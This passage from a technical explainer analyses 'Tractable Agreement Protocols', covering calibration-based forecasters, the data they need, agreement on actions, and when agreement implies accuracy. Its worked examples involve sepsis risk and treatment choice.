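Converse uses the original model, the *base model*, only for the opening estimate of each day. Each of its later estimates comes from a small forecasting program. There is one for each combination of a round and a bucket, the range that contains the doctor's last estimate. If the doctor says 0.65 in round 2 and the buckets are 0.2 wide, Converse uses the forecaster for round 3 and the bucket from 0.6 to 0.8, creating it if needed. That forecaster's record contains only the outcomes of earlier days when Converse used it. When the day's outcome arrives, Converse adds it to the record of every forecaster it used that day.

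The table shows three days with ε = 0.1. Forecaster A handles the bucket from 0.6 to 0.8 in round 3, and forecaster B handles the same bucket in round 5. New forecasters start at 0.5.

| Day | Round 1: base model | Round 2: doctor | Round 3: A | Round 4: doctor | Round 5: B | Round 6: doctor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.55 | sepsis |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.6 | | | | no sepsis |
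| 3 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.6 | | sepsis |

On day 1, neither forecaster has a record, so both predict 0.5, and the conversation ends when the doctor's prediction comes within 0.1 of that. The patient develops sepsis, which moves both forecasters up to 0.6. On day 2, A's 0.6 is close enough to the doctor's 0.65 to end the conversation, so only A is updated when this patient stays well. By day 3, A is back at 0.5 and B is still at 0.6.

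(The printed pseudocode empties its list of consulted forecasters at the start of every round, so many of them would never receive the outcome. The proof requires all of them to receive it.)

Each forecaster handles exactly one of the groups of days on which conversation calibration is measured, so the model is conversation-calibrated if every forecaster is close to calibrated on its own days.

### Two ways to measure miscalibration

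The forecasters have to stay calibrated even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. How well they can do this depends on how the error is measured. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). With p for the forecast and y for the outcome, it is

ECE = sum over all values v of | sum of (p − y) over the days with p = v |.

Conversation calibration uses distance to calibration instead. In symbols, it is

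CalDist = minimum, over all perfectly calibrated sequences q, of the sum of |p − q| over all days.

The distance is never larger than the ECE, because replacing each forecast with the average outcome on the days with that forecast produces a calibrated sequence, and the total change equals the ECE.

But the ECE can be far larger. Qiao and Zheng (2024) point out in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* that tiny changes to the forecasts can put every day in its own group, which sharply raises the ECE but hardly affects the distance.

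An adversary can exploit this sensitivity when a forecaster follows a fixed rule, because it can work out each forecast in advance. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes an attack in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 1/2, and forecasts of the same value always err in the same direction, so the ECE is at least T/2 after T days. Under the same attack, a forecaster that alternates between 0.499 and 0.501 has a distance of only 0.001 per day.

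Choosing forecasts at random defeats this attack, but no forecaster can guarantee an ECE that grows as slowly as √T. The best known lower bound is of order T^0.54389. The agreement theorem requires only a bound on the distance to calibration. Qiao and Zheng proved that a forecaster can keep this distance to order √T, although theirs has to solve a game whose size is doubly exponential in T.

### Almost-One-Step-Ahead

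*An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) replaced that game with a few lines of arithmetic. Converse uses the paper's forecaster, Almost-One-Step-Ahead, which imitates an imaginary forecaster that sees the outcome before choosing between two neighbouring values.

The values lie on a grid with spacing 1/m. For each value, the imaginary forecaster keeps a running *bias*, the total of forecast minus outcome on the days it chose that value. Each day it finds two neighbouring values, the lower with a bias of zero or less and the upper with a bias of zero or more. Such a pair always exists, because a forecast of 0 can never be too high and a forecast of 1 can never be too low. After seeing the outcome, it picks whichever of the two values is nearer to that outcome.

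If the outcome is 1, it picks the upper value, whose bias was zero or positive and now falls. If the outcome is 0, it picks the lower value, whose bias was zero or negative and now rises. New errors therefore offset old ones, and no value's bias ever exceeds 1 in size. The grid has m + 1 values, so the ECE is at most m + 1.

The real forecaster finds the same pair but has to speak before the outcome is known, so it announces either of the two. Forecaster A, with a grid of tenths, always announces the lower one:

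| Day | Pair | A announces | Outcome | Imaginary choice | Bias at 0.6 afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The announced value is always within 1/m of the imaginary one, so the differences add up to at most T/m over T days. The distance to calibration is therefore at most T/m + m + 1. With m = √T, this bound is 2√T + 1. After 10,000 days, the distance is at most 201, or about 0.02 per day.

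In Converse, a forecaster can't choose the best grid at the start because the number of days it will handle is unknown. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* starts the forecaster with an estimate of that number and restarts it with a larger estimate whenever the estimated days have passed. The error still grows like √T, with a larger constant.

### Fourteen trillion days

The number of days needed depends on the bucket width, g. Bucketing adds an error of order g. After N days, a forecaster's error per day is about 1/√N, so reducing it to g takes about 1/g² days. Each of the 1/g buckets needs that many days, so the total is about 1/g³ days.

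The proof of Theorem 3.5 sets g to T^(−1/3), and the combined cost of buckets and miscalibration is then 12/T^(1/3) per round. For agreement within 2/(ε²δ) rounds, this must be at most ε²δ/2, which requires

T ≥ (24/(ε²δ))³ = 13,824/(ε⁶δ³).

For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 24,000³, or about 1.4 × 10¹³ days. It corresponds to 24,000 buckets averaging 576 million days each. This would take 38 billion years at one patient a day, and about 38,000 years in a health system with a million patients a day.

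The constant 24 isn't exact. It leaves out the 2 in 2√T + 1, and including that would raise the constant to 36. It also counts both parties' errors in every round, although only one of them speaks, and correcting this halves the constant. With both changes, the figure is 5.8 trillion days, before allowing for forecasters that have to restart.

### Whether faster calibration would help

A slower-growing calibration error would reduce the number of days, but little improvement appears possible. Ji and Gu (2026) proved in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that √T is the best possible rate for distance to calibration against an adversary. Earlier work had shown only that an error of order T^(1/3) is unavoidable. Ji and Gu's adversary makes an outcome of 1 more likely when past outcomes have exceeded the forecasts, and less likely when they have fallen short, so a forecaster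 that tries to undo its past errors creates errors elsewhere.

The classical T^(2/3) rate for ECE dates from 1998, and progress since then has been slight. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, lowered the exponent to about 0.6629, but their proof doesn't provide an efficient forecaster. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives an efficient forecaster that lowers the exponent below 2/3 by an unspecified amount.

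The table puts these rates into the formula from Theorem 3.5, with ε = δ = 0.1 and all hidden constants set to 1.

| Error after N days | Measure | Status | Days required |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^(2/3) | ECE | known since 1998 | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| N^0.6629 | ECE | Dai and Fishelson | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| N^0.5439 | ECE | lower bound; not known to be achievable | 9.6 × 10¹³ |
| N^(1/2) | distance | Almost-One-Step-Ahead; the best possible rate | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
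| N^(1/3) | distance | ruled out by Ji and Gu | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ |

A different measure of calibration error could reduce the number of days. *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) achieves a rate of about T^(1/3) for *ℓ2-calibration error*, which squares the gap between each forecast and the average outcome that follows it. Theorem 3.1 doesn't cover this measure as stated, but the agreement proof is about squared error and can be reworked to use ℓ2-calibration error. The number of days then grows like 1/(ε⁵δ^2.5), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the constants were similar, this would be more than a hundred times fewer days at ε = δ = 0.1, but still tens of billions.

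### Why practice could be kinder

These figures are the proof's worst-case requirements and don't predict how long a hospital would have to wait. Even when the parties only have to come within 0.5 of each other on half the days (ε = δ = 0.5), the formula gives 7 million days.

Patients also don't choose their outcomes to defeat a forecaster. Qiao and Zheng showed that if the outcomes are known to be independent fair coin flips, a forecaster can keep its distance to calibration on the order of (log T)^(3/2). If errors grew that slowly in every bucket, the number of days would depend on the square of 24/(ε²δ) instead of the cube. At ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 600 million days, again without logarithmic factors. Real outcomes are harder to predict than these coin flips because nobody knows the odds in advance.

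People tend to speak in round numbers, which also helps. A doctor who uses only multiples of 5 per cent can fill at most 21 buckets per round, however narrow the buckets are. With 10,000 cases in each bucket, or 210,000 in total, the model's error in that round would be about 0.02 per day. That error is too large for the theorem at ε = δ = 0.1, but it might be small enough for a useful conversation. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* contains no experiments that test whether it is.

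### What the model knows but doesn't use

On day 3 in the first table, the base model estimated the patient's risk at 0.10, the doctor said 0.75, and Converse replied 0.5. It would have replied 0.5 even if the base model had estimated 0.90. From the third round on, the reply depends only on the round, the doctor's bucket and past outcomes, not on the patient's data or the model's opening estimate.

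After its first estimate, Converse only corrects the doctor's numbers. The tutorial by Collina and colleagues uses the same method to improve a single predictor. All cases where it predicted 70 per cent go to one calibration algorithm, all cases where it predicted 20 per cent go to another, and so on. Such corrections protect accuracy, but they can leave much of the model's information unused.

Suppose the model sees a lab result, high or low, and the doctor sees whether the patient has a fever. The four combinations are equally common, and the risks of sepsis are:

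| | High lab result | Low lab result |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| No fever | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The lab result alone is uninformative about the risk, so the model opens with 0.5 for everyone. The doctor answers 0.6 for patients with a fever and 0.4 for the rest. These answers are conversation calibrated. A Bayesian model would infer from 0.6 that the patient has a fever, combine this with the lab result, and reply 0.8 or 0.4 depending on that result. Converse instead looks up the average outcome after the doctor says 0.6, replies with about 0.6, and the conversation ends. The mean squared error is 0.24, whereas predictions using both parties' combined evidence would have an error of 0.20.

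A related problem affects Corollary 3.10, in which both parties run Converse. The second speaker's opening estimate comes from its own base model, which ignores what the first speaker just said, so it may not be conversation calibrated. If the first speaker correctly says 0.1 for half the patients and 0.7 for the other half, and the second always opens with 0.4, the first will soon learn to reply 0.4. They then agree, but the error has risen from 0.15 to 0.24, which violates the corollary's guarantee that it won't exceed either base model's. The second speaker can avoid this by keeping a separate forecaster for each combination of the first speaker's bucket and its own base estimate, but each forecaster then has fewer days to learn from.

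That repair wouldn't help with the lab result, because the base model predicts 0.5 either way. The model would need to make a new estimate from the patient's data after the doctor speaks, and keep that estimate calibrated. In *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) give an algorithm for the second step. It adjusts each day's estimate so that the ECE is at most η per day, while the mean squared error rises by no more than η². This takes on the order of 1/η³ days, which they prove is the best possible. For η = 0.01, that is about a million days per bucket if the constant is 1, compared with about 40,000 for Almost-One-Step-Ahead to reach a distance of 0.01 per day.

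## Agreeing on an action instead of a number

In the protocols described so far, each message is a single number, such as the risk of sepsis, but a treatment decision can depend on much more. The tutorial by Collina and colleagues gives the example of forecasting a patient's vital signs, laboratory values, organ function and signs of infection over the next 24 hours, which produces a list of d numbers. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* extends its agreement theorem to these lists, then offers an alternative that needs less communication, in which each party names only the treatment it thinks best.

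### What long lists cost

Two lists agree within ε if they differ by less than ε in every position. Calibration for every possible list is infeasible, because 20 numbers with ten ranges each make 10^20 lists. The theorem therefore requires conversation calibration in each position separately, regardless of what the parties said about the other positions. That leaves 100 combinations in each position, or 2,000 in all.

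By Theorem 4.2, the parties then agree on a fraction 1 − δ of days within

K ≤ d/(ε²δ − β)

rounds, where β is again the price of buckets and imperfect calibration, now d times as large. For 20 numbers with ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 20,000 rounds even if β is negligible.

The factor d arises because the proof adds up the squared errors in all d positions. This total can start as high as d, but two lists may disagree in just one position, which lowers the total by only about ε². The proof avoids a second factor of d because the improvements in all positions also add up, even though each position improves on only a fraction 1/d of the days if the disagreements are spread evenly.

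The amount of data needed grows faster. If both parties use the previous section's method in every position, they need about (24d/(ε²δ))³ days, or about 10^17 days for d = 20 numbers.

The factor d in the number of rounds disappears if the list gives the probabilities of d mutually exclusive outcomes. Exactly one of them happens, so a party that is calibrated in every position has a total squared error of at most 1. But the parties can then agree in every position while expecting entirely different outcomes. Suppose there are 40 possible diagnoses, and the model gives 5 per cent to each of the first 20 while the doctor gives 5 per cent to each of the others. Their probabilities differ by 0.05 in every position, so they agree within 0.1, even though no diagnosis gets a positive probability from both. To rule this out, they would have to shrink ε in proportion to 1/d, which multiplies the number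 of rounds by d².

### Naming the best treatment

Suppose a patient has a fever that could come from a bacterial infection, a viral infection or a reaction to a drug. The table gives the *utility* of each treatment, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it works in each case.

| Treatment | Bacterial | Viral | Drug reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Antiviral | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
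| Stop the drug | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Each party privately forecasts the probabilities of the three causes, calculates the expected utility of each treatment, and names the best one. Write U(a, p) for the expected utility of treatment a under forecast p. If the doctor has forecast p_h and names a_h, and the model has forecast p_m and names a_m, they are in ε-agreement when

U(a_m, p_h) ≥ U(a_h, p_h) − ε and U(a_h, p_m) ≥ U(a_m, p_m) − ε.

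This condition means that each party judges, by its own forecast, that the other's proposal is within ε of the best. Each can check its half of the condition without seeing the other's numbers.

Here is one conversation with ε = 0.1. Forecasts list the three causes in the order of the table.

| Round | Speaker | Private forecast | Antibiotics | Antiviral | Stop the drug | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
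| 1 | Model | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.30 | Antibiotics |
| 2 | Doctor | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.62 | Stop the drug |
| 3 | Model | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.50 | Antiviral |
| 4 | Doctor | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.58 | Antiviral |

In round 2, the doctor expects 0.17 more from stopping the drug than from antibiotics, so the conversation continues. In round 3, the model rates the antiviral 0.19 above the doctor's proposal. In round 4, both name the antiviral, so they stop. Their probabilities of a drug reaction are still 0.1 and 0.3, so they would have had to continue if they had been exchanging forecasts.

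### Calibration for pairs of actions

The corresponding condition is *decision conversation calibration*. For every round k and every pair of actions a and a′,

sum of (p − y) over all days on which the other party named a in round k − 1 and this party named a′ in round k is 0,

in each of the d positions. Here p is this party's private forecast and y is the true outcome, written as a list with 1 for the actual cause and 0 for the others. Three treatments make nine pairs per round, however many outcomes there are. The full definition allows a small error for each pair.

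Suppose that on 100 days the doctor answers "antibiotics" with "stop the drug", each time with the forecast from round 2. Calibration means that 20 of these patients have a bacterial infection, 30 a viral one and 50 a drug reaction. Antibiotics would have given a total utility of 45 on those days, and stopping the drug gives 62. The average gain is therefore 0.17 per patient, as the doctor expected.

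Theorem 5.2 states that if both parties meet this condition, they reach ε-agreement on a fraction 1 − δ of days within

K ≤ 1/(2εδ − γ) + 1

rounds, where γ measures their calibration errors and shrinks toward zero as the days accumulate. Corollary 5.3 simplifies this to 1/(εδ) + 1 rounds when γ is at most εδ. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 101 rounds, whether there are three possible outcomes or three thousand. The number of outcomes affects only γ, and so the number of days required.

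The proof tracks the average utility of the treatments the speakers name. If, in some round, more than a fraction δ of conversations continue because the speaker expects to gain more than ε by changing the treatment, average utility rises by more than εδ. Utility can't exceed 1, so this can happen in fewer than 1/(εδ) rounds. The 2 in the theorem comes from a counting error. The proof adds up the gains two rounds at a time but then multiplies by the number of single rounds. With the correct count, the bound approaches 101 as γ goes to 0.

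Squared error gives a round bound that grows as 1/ε² because small mistakes in a forecast add very little to it. Correcting an estimate that is off by 0.1 reduces the squared error by only 0.01. A disagreement about actions is measured in utility, so resolving one of size 0.1 raises utility by 0.1. But the two values of ε are in different units, and 101 rounds of naming treatments don't achieve the same thing as 1,000 rounds of exchanging probabilities.

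The paper also bounds the number of rounds in a single conversation between two Bayesians with a common prior. The printed bound is 3/(2εδ) + 1, but correcting the count makes it 3/(εδ) + 1. If they exchange full lists, the bound is 3d/(ε²δ).

### Whose objection counts

A more serious gap is that the proof assumes the current speaker expects to gain more than ε from the change whenever a conversation continues. Under the definition of agreement, a conversation can also continue because the previous speaker would not accept the new proposal. If the doctor's forecast in round 4 had been 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, stopping the drug would have scored 0.62 and the antiviral 0.54, so the doctor would have proposed stopping the drug but could have accepted the antiviral. On the model's last forecast, stopping the drug scores 0.19 less than the antiviral, so the conversation would have continued even though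 the doctor expected to gain only 0.08 from the change.

Such conversations can go on forever. In one example, there are three coin tosses a day and six possible actions, each a bet on one result that pays 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

- The model bets correctly on the first coin and gives even odds on the other two.
- The doctor's forecast is right about the first two coins and gives even odds on the third. Two bets tie for best, and the doctor names the one on the second coin. The model objects, because its last forecast gave that coin even odds.
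- The model's next forecast is right about the second and third coins and gives even odds on the first. It names the bet on the third coin, and the doctor objects for the same reason.

The parties can cycle through the three coins forever. Every forecast is unbiased for the pair of bets named, and every bet pays 1, so utility cannot increase. The parties keep forgetting what they knew, which the calibration condition permits because it extends back only one message.

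A small change to the rules repairs the proof. If a party forecasts that the last proposed treatment is within ε of its own best, it repeats that proposal and the conversation ends. The final treatment is then the best by one party's forecast and within ε of the best by the other's. If calibration applies to the treatments as announced, every continuing conversation gains more than ε on average, and the bound of 1/(εδ) + 1 holds.

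### Converse-Action

Converse-Action, the paper's algorithm for the model's side, takes its first recommendation from the existing prediction model. For each later round, it runs a separate copy of UnbiasedPrediction, a method that Georgy Noarov and colleagues published in 2023. The copy forecasts all d numbers, and Converse-Action recommends the treatment that is best under that forecast.

UnbiasedPrediction's forecasts must be unbiased for every pair of treatments, even though the forecast itself determines which treatment the model recommends. The tutorial explains such methods as a betting game. Each day, an imaginary opponent bets on where the forecasts will be biased, putting more money on the biases that have been largest so far. The forecaster chooses a forecast, partly at random, that gives the opponent no expected profit whatever the outcome. Since a good betting strategy would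 profit from any persistent bias, the forecasts can't have one. After T days, the total bias for each pair is at most on the order of √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

There are |A|² pairs, where |A| is the number of actions, and their errors add up across all d positions. By Theorem 5.9, the number of days required is on the order of

L²d³|A|⁵/(ε²δ²),

where L measures how strongly utility depends on the outcome and is at most 1 for a table like the one above. There is also a factor for the small probability that the random forecasts fail. The powers are slightly generous: the proof arrives at d²|A|⁴ times logarithms and then rounds up.

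With three outcomes, three treatments, ε = δ = 0.1 and all the constants set to 1, this is about 66 million days. A health system with a million patients a day would reach that number in about two months. It is far below the 14 trillion days for agreeing on a single probability. With 20 outcomes and ten treatments, the number rises to 8 trillion.

Like Converse, Converse-Action doesn't use the patient's data after its opening message. The doctor's side is also harder to audit than before, because the doctor never announces a forecast. One can still check from the records whether the treatments the doctor switched to did better on average than the ones they replaced, which is all the repaired proof requires.

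### What the name of an action leaves out

An action doesn't reveal how strongly the speaker prefers it. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* shows the effect with a chain of products much like Aaronson's. Alice holds the bits b₁ and b₃, and Bob holds b₂, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. They have to choose between two actions, and the probability that the first is correct is

1/2 + 0.2b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.1b₁b₂b₃.

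If they announce probabilities, each message reveals one more bit, and the third message is exactly right. If they name actions, Alice's choice reveals b₁. Bob's bit can weaken the case for her choice but can't reverse it, so he names the same action whatever his bit is. Alice therefore learns nothing, and they both keep naming that action.

In a quarter of cases, the three bits together favour the other action. The harm is modest, because the better action is correct with probability 0.55, compared with 0.45 for the agreed one. Averaged over all cases, naming actions lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

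### One utility table for both parties

The theorem requires both parties to know and use the same utility table. Utility must also be linear in the forecast, so that an action's average utility over many days depends only on the average outcome. Any table meets this condition if the d outcomes are mutually exclusive, because expected utility is then a weighted average. The condition can fail if the outcomes are separate signs, such as fever and low blood pressure, and the harm depends on whether they occur together. The parties then have to treat every combination as its own outcome. Ten yes-or-no signs make 1,024 combinations, which multiplies the days required by about a million.

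The outcome must also be something the treatment doesn't change, since the proof compares how well two treatments would have done on the same day. The cause of a fever qualifies if doctors eventually learn it, but the patient's recovery doesn't.

If the parties want different things, they may never agree, even when their forecasts are identical. Suppose both know that the infection is viral, but the model's table includes the cost of drugs and rates waiting 0.2 above the antiviral, while the doctor's rates the antiviral 0.2 above waiting. With ε = 0.1, each will always reject the other's proposal. Each change raises the speaker's utility and lowers the listener's, so no common quantity rises toward a limit. Bedaywi and colleagues also assume a shared reward in their work on short protocols for choosing actions.

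## When two parties agree on the wrong answer

Two Bayesians with the same prior and the same goal can agree immediately and still miss an answer that their combined information would give them. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the results differ. Whatever they see, both say the probability is 1/2, so neither learns anything from the other's number. If Alice had told Bob her result instead, he would have known the answer.

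Their *pooled estimate*, the one they would hold if each knew everything the other knew, is either 0 or 1. The estimate they agree on has a mean squared error of 1/4, no better than that of someone who has seen neither coin. This is consistent with Aaronson's theorem, which concerns only the distance between the two estimates. The agreed estimate is also calibrated, since the coins differ half the time. As *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) points out, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis noted in 1982 that agreement need not pool the parties' information.

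According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, they also proved that exact ties like this one are exceptional. If the prior is itself chosen at random in a natural way, one round of exact announcements almost certainly reveals everything relevant. A slight bias in the coins is enough to break the tie. If each lands heads with probability 0.51, Alice says 0.49 after heads and 0.51 after tails, which tells Bob what she saw. But the problem is not rare when agreement is only approximate, because parties who round to the nearest tenth, or who stop once they are within 0.05 of each other, would still settle on about 1/2.

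### Substitutes and complements

One way to value evidence is by how much it lowers the mean squared error. Alice's coin is worth nothing on its own, but it is worth 1/4 to someone who has already seen Bob's. The two coins are *informational complements*, because each makes the other more valuable. Signals are *informational substitutes* when each is worth less to someone who already has the other. *Informational Substitutes* (2017), by Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner, formally defined both ideas and applied them to prediction markets, where traders bet on an outcome and the price serves as a forecast.

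Two medical tests can be substitutes. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability 1/2. Alice sees the result of one test and Bob sees the result of another. Each test is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | Coin flips | Medical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error with no evidence | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Squared error with one party's evidence | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Squared error with both parties' evidence | 0 | 0.118 |
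| Value of the first signal | 0 | 0.09 |
| Value of the second signal | 0.25 | 0.042 |

If both tests are positive, Alice opens with 0.8. Bob infers that her test was positive, combines it with his own, and says 0.94. Alice can now infer his result, and both have reached the pooled estimate. If his test had been negative, the two results would have cancelled out and he would have said 1/2.

Both estimates were 0.8 before the parties spoke, so they already matched, at a number that was too low. The estimates match whenever the tests give the same result, which is 68 per cent of the time. In the other 32 per cent, one party starts at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. The theorems average over all cases, so matching in some of them doesn't count as agreement here.

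### The rectangle condition

Diminishing returns at the start of a conversation aren't enough to make agreement accurate. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a counterexample. Alice and Bob see the same coin flip, each holds a private bit, and both estimate the probability that their bits differ. The bits match with probability 0.9 after heads and differ with probability 0.9 after tails. Both parties therefore say 0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails, so they always agree, but pooling their bits would give an estimate of 0 or 1.

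Alice's evidence is worth 0.16 to someone who knows nothing and 0.09 to someone who has Bob's, so it has diminishing returns overall. But all of the 0.16 comes from the coin that both parties saw. Once that coin is known to be heads, her bit is worth nothing by itself and 0.09 to someone who has Bob's bit, so the remaining problem has the same structure as the two coin flips.

Frongillo and colleagues therefore require diminishing returns in every situation a conversation could lead to. Each message rules out some of the signals its speaker might hold. At any point, a set S of signals remains possible for Alice and a set T for Bob, in any combination the prior allows. These pairs are called a *rectangle* because they would form one in a table with Alice's signals as rows and Bob's as columns.

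For a given rectangle, let c be the estimate of Charlie, the observer who knows only that the signals lie in S and T. Let a and b be Alice's and Bob's estimates, p the pooled estimate, and y the quantity itself. The signals satisfy *rectangle substitutes* if, for every rectangle,

mean((y − b)²) − mean((y − p)²) ≤ mean((y − c)²) − mean((y − a)²),

where the means are over the cases in that rectangle. The left side is the value of Alice's signal to Bob, and the right side is its value to Charlie. By the identity behind Aaronson's proof, each reduction in error equals a mean squared change of estimate, so the condition simplifies to

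mean((p − b)²) ≤ mean((a − c)²).

The condition is that Bob is, on average, no further from the pooled estimate than Charlie is from Alice. The coin flips violate this as badly as possible. Charlie and Alice both say 1/2, so the right side of the inequality (Charlie to Alice) is 0, while the left side (Bob to the pooled estimate) is 1/4. The medical tests satisfy it. Each test has only two possible results, so only the full rectangle needs checking, and there the left side is 0.042 and the right side is 0.09.

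### From near agreement to accuracy

In the main theorem of Frongillo and colleagues, ε bounds a squared distance, unlike in Aaronson's definition. Two parties with estimates a and b ε-agree if mean((a − b)²)/4 is at most ε, and a party is ε-accurate if the mean squared distance between its estimate and the pooled one is at most ε. Under rectangle substitutes, any conversation that ends in ε-agreement, however short, leaves both parties 10ε^(1/3)-accurate.

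The proof is based on what Bob would gain from learning Alice's approximate estimate, and then from learning the rest of her evidence. Let g be the mean squared gap between Alice's and Bob's estimates.

- **Dividing the scale.** Split the range from 0 to 1 into N intervals, each at most 2/N wide. A randomly placed boundary is unlikely to fall between two numbers that are close together. It is therefore possible to place the boundaries so that Alice's and Bob's estimates land in different intervals with probability at most N√g.
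- **Telling Bob the interval.** Suppose Bob learns which interval contains Alice's estimate. He could nearly always have guessed it, because his own estimate is usually in the same one. The news therefore changes his estimate by little, at most 2N√g in mean square.
- **Telling Bob the rest.** Now suppose he learns her exact signal. By the rectangle condition, this is worth no more to him than to someone who knows only the interval. That person's estimate was already within 2/N of Alice's, so the value is at most 4/N².

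Bob's mean squared distance from the pooled estimate is the sum of the two changes, which is at most 4/N² + 2N√g. Choosing N = g^(−1/6) makes this bound 6g^(1/3), which is below 10ε^(1/3) because g is at most 4ε. The same argument works for Alice.

The last step fails for the coin flips. Alice's estimate is 1/2 whichever signal she has, so the interval contains both of her possible signals. Learning her signal doesn't help an outsider predict the answer, but it tells Bob what the answer is.

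The cube root makes the guarantee weak. A Bayesian's mean squared distance from the pooled estimate never exceeds 1/4, so the theorem is informative only if the typical gap between the parties is below about 0.008. Guaranteeing a typical distance of 0.1 requires a gap of at most about 0.00006.

Much of this loss comes from assuming only that Alice and Bob are close to each other. If they are also close to Charlie, meaning that they have already said most of what they know, the simplified condition bounds their distance from the pooled estimate directly. An appendix to the paper shows that if the average of their two mean squared distances from Charlie is ε, both are 2ε-accurate, with no cube root in the bound.

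The theorem also covers measures of error other than squared distance. Estimates of 10^(−10) and 10^(−2) for the chance of a catastrophe are very close by squared distance, though one is a hundred million times the other. Under Kullback–Leibler divergence, the disagreement is large. Agreement under this measure still implies accuracy if the rectangle condition holds for the same measure, and the bound is then of order ε^(1/3)(log 1/ε)^(2/3).

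### Two messages instead of a trillion

The parties can get close to the pooled estimate by combining the theorem with Aaronson's protocol, in which they send "high", "low" or "medium". They set the protocol's parameter to ε³/1000, which demands much closer agreement than the accuracy they want, and become ε-accurate after exchanging on the order of 1/ε³ bits. A typical distance of 0.1 from the pooled estimate corresponds to an ε of 0.01, for which the paper's constants give a limit of a trillion messages.

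A much shorter protocol achieves the same result. Alice and Bob each send only their opening estimate, rounded to the nearest multiple of some number r. Any two signals that would lead Alice to send the same number give estimates within r of each other, so Charlie's estimate is within r of hers. By the rectangle condition, the typical distance between Bob's estimate and the pooled estimate is then at most r, and the same holds for Alice's. The protocol takes on the order of log(1/r) bits. With r = 0.1 there are eleven possible messages, so four bits from each party are enough.

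No protocol can improve much on this growth rate. Aaronson's lower bound of order log(1/ε) bits uses the average of two independent random numbers, which satisfies rectangle substitutes with equality on every rectangle.

If Alice doesn't round at all, Charlie's estimate equals hers as soon as she speaks. The right side of the simplified condition is then 0, so the condition requires Bob's next estimate to be exactly the pooled one. Any example in which exact announcements need a long conversation therefore violates the condition. Aaronson's chain of products does, because each product of two random signs depends on whether Alice's and Bob's bits match, as in the coin-flip example. The nine-state example also violates it, since Alice's first announcement isn't always enough to bring Bob to the pooled estimate. Yet the parties in that example end at the pooled estimate in every state, so the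 condition is sufficient for accuracy but not necessary.

Rectangle substitutes also make agreement last, which Aaronson's theorem doesn't guarantee. Once two parties ε-agree, they remain in 10ε^(1/3)-agreement however long they keep talking. This is because when they nearly agree, both their estimates are close to the pooled estimate. Further messages can't increase their mean squared distance from it, so the two estimates stay close to each other.

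### Counting information in bits

Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) independently reached a similar conclusion in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*. They assume that the parties' signals are independent given the outcome. In the medical example, this means that once we know whether the patient has the disease, one test result doesn't help predict the other. They measure evidence by *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

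Let A and B be the two signals, W the outcome, and I(A; B) the mutual information between A and B. A vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The proof depends on the identity

I(A; B) − I(A; B | W) = I(B; W) − I(B; W | A).

The first term on the left is never negative, and the second is 0 because the signals are independent given the outcome. The right side therefore can't be negative either, so Bob's signal gives no more information about the outcome to someone who has Alice's signal than to someone who doesn't. In the medical example, it gives 0.278 bits alone and 0.182 bits after hers. For the coin flips, the left side is −1 because the coins are independent until someone reveals whether they differ, and after that each determines the other. Bob's coin alone gives no information about whether they differ, but it gives one bit after Alice's.

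If the two parties' signals are independent given the outcome, they remain so after any conversation, since each message rules out only the speaker's own signals. So if neither party could give someone who has heard the conversation more than ε further bits of information about the outcome, the two together could give at most 2ε. This bound has no cube root, partly because Kong and Schoenebeck define consensus by how much the parties could still tell an outside listener rather than by the gap between their estimates.

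The conversation is even simpler with exact announcements, because each party only has to multiply the odds just announced by the strength of its own evidence. In the medical example, Alice's positive test raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, and Bob's raises them to 16:1, which is the probability of 0.94 from before. Once both have spoken, they hold the pooled estimate.

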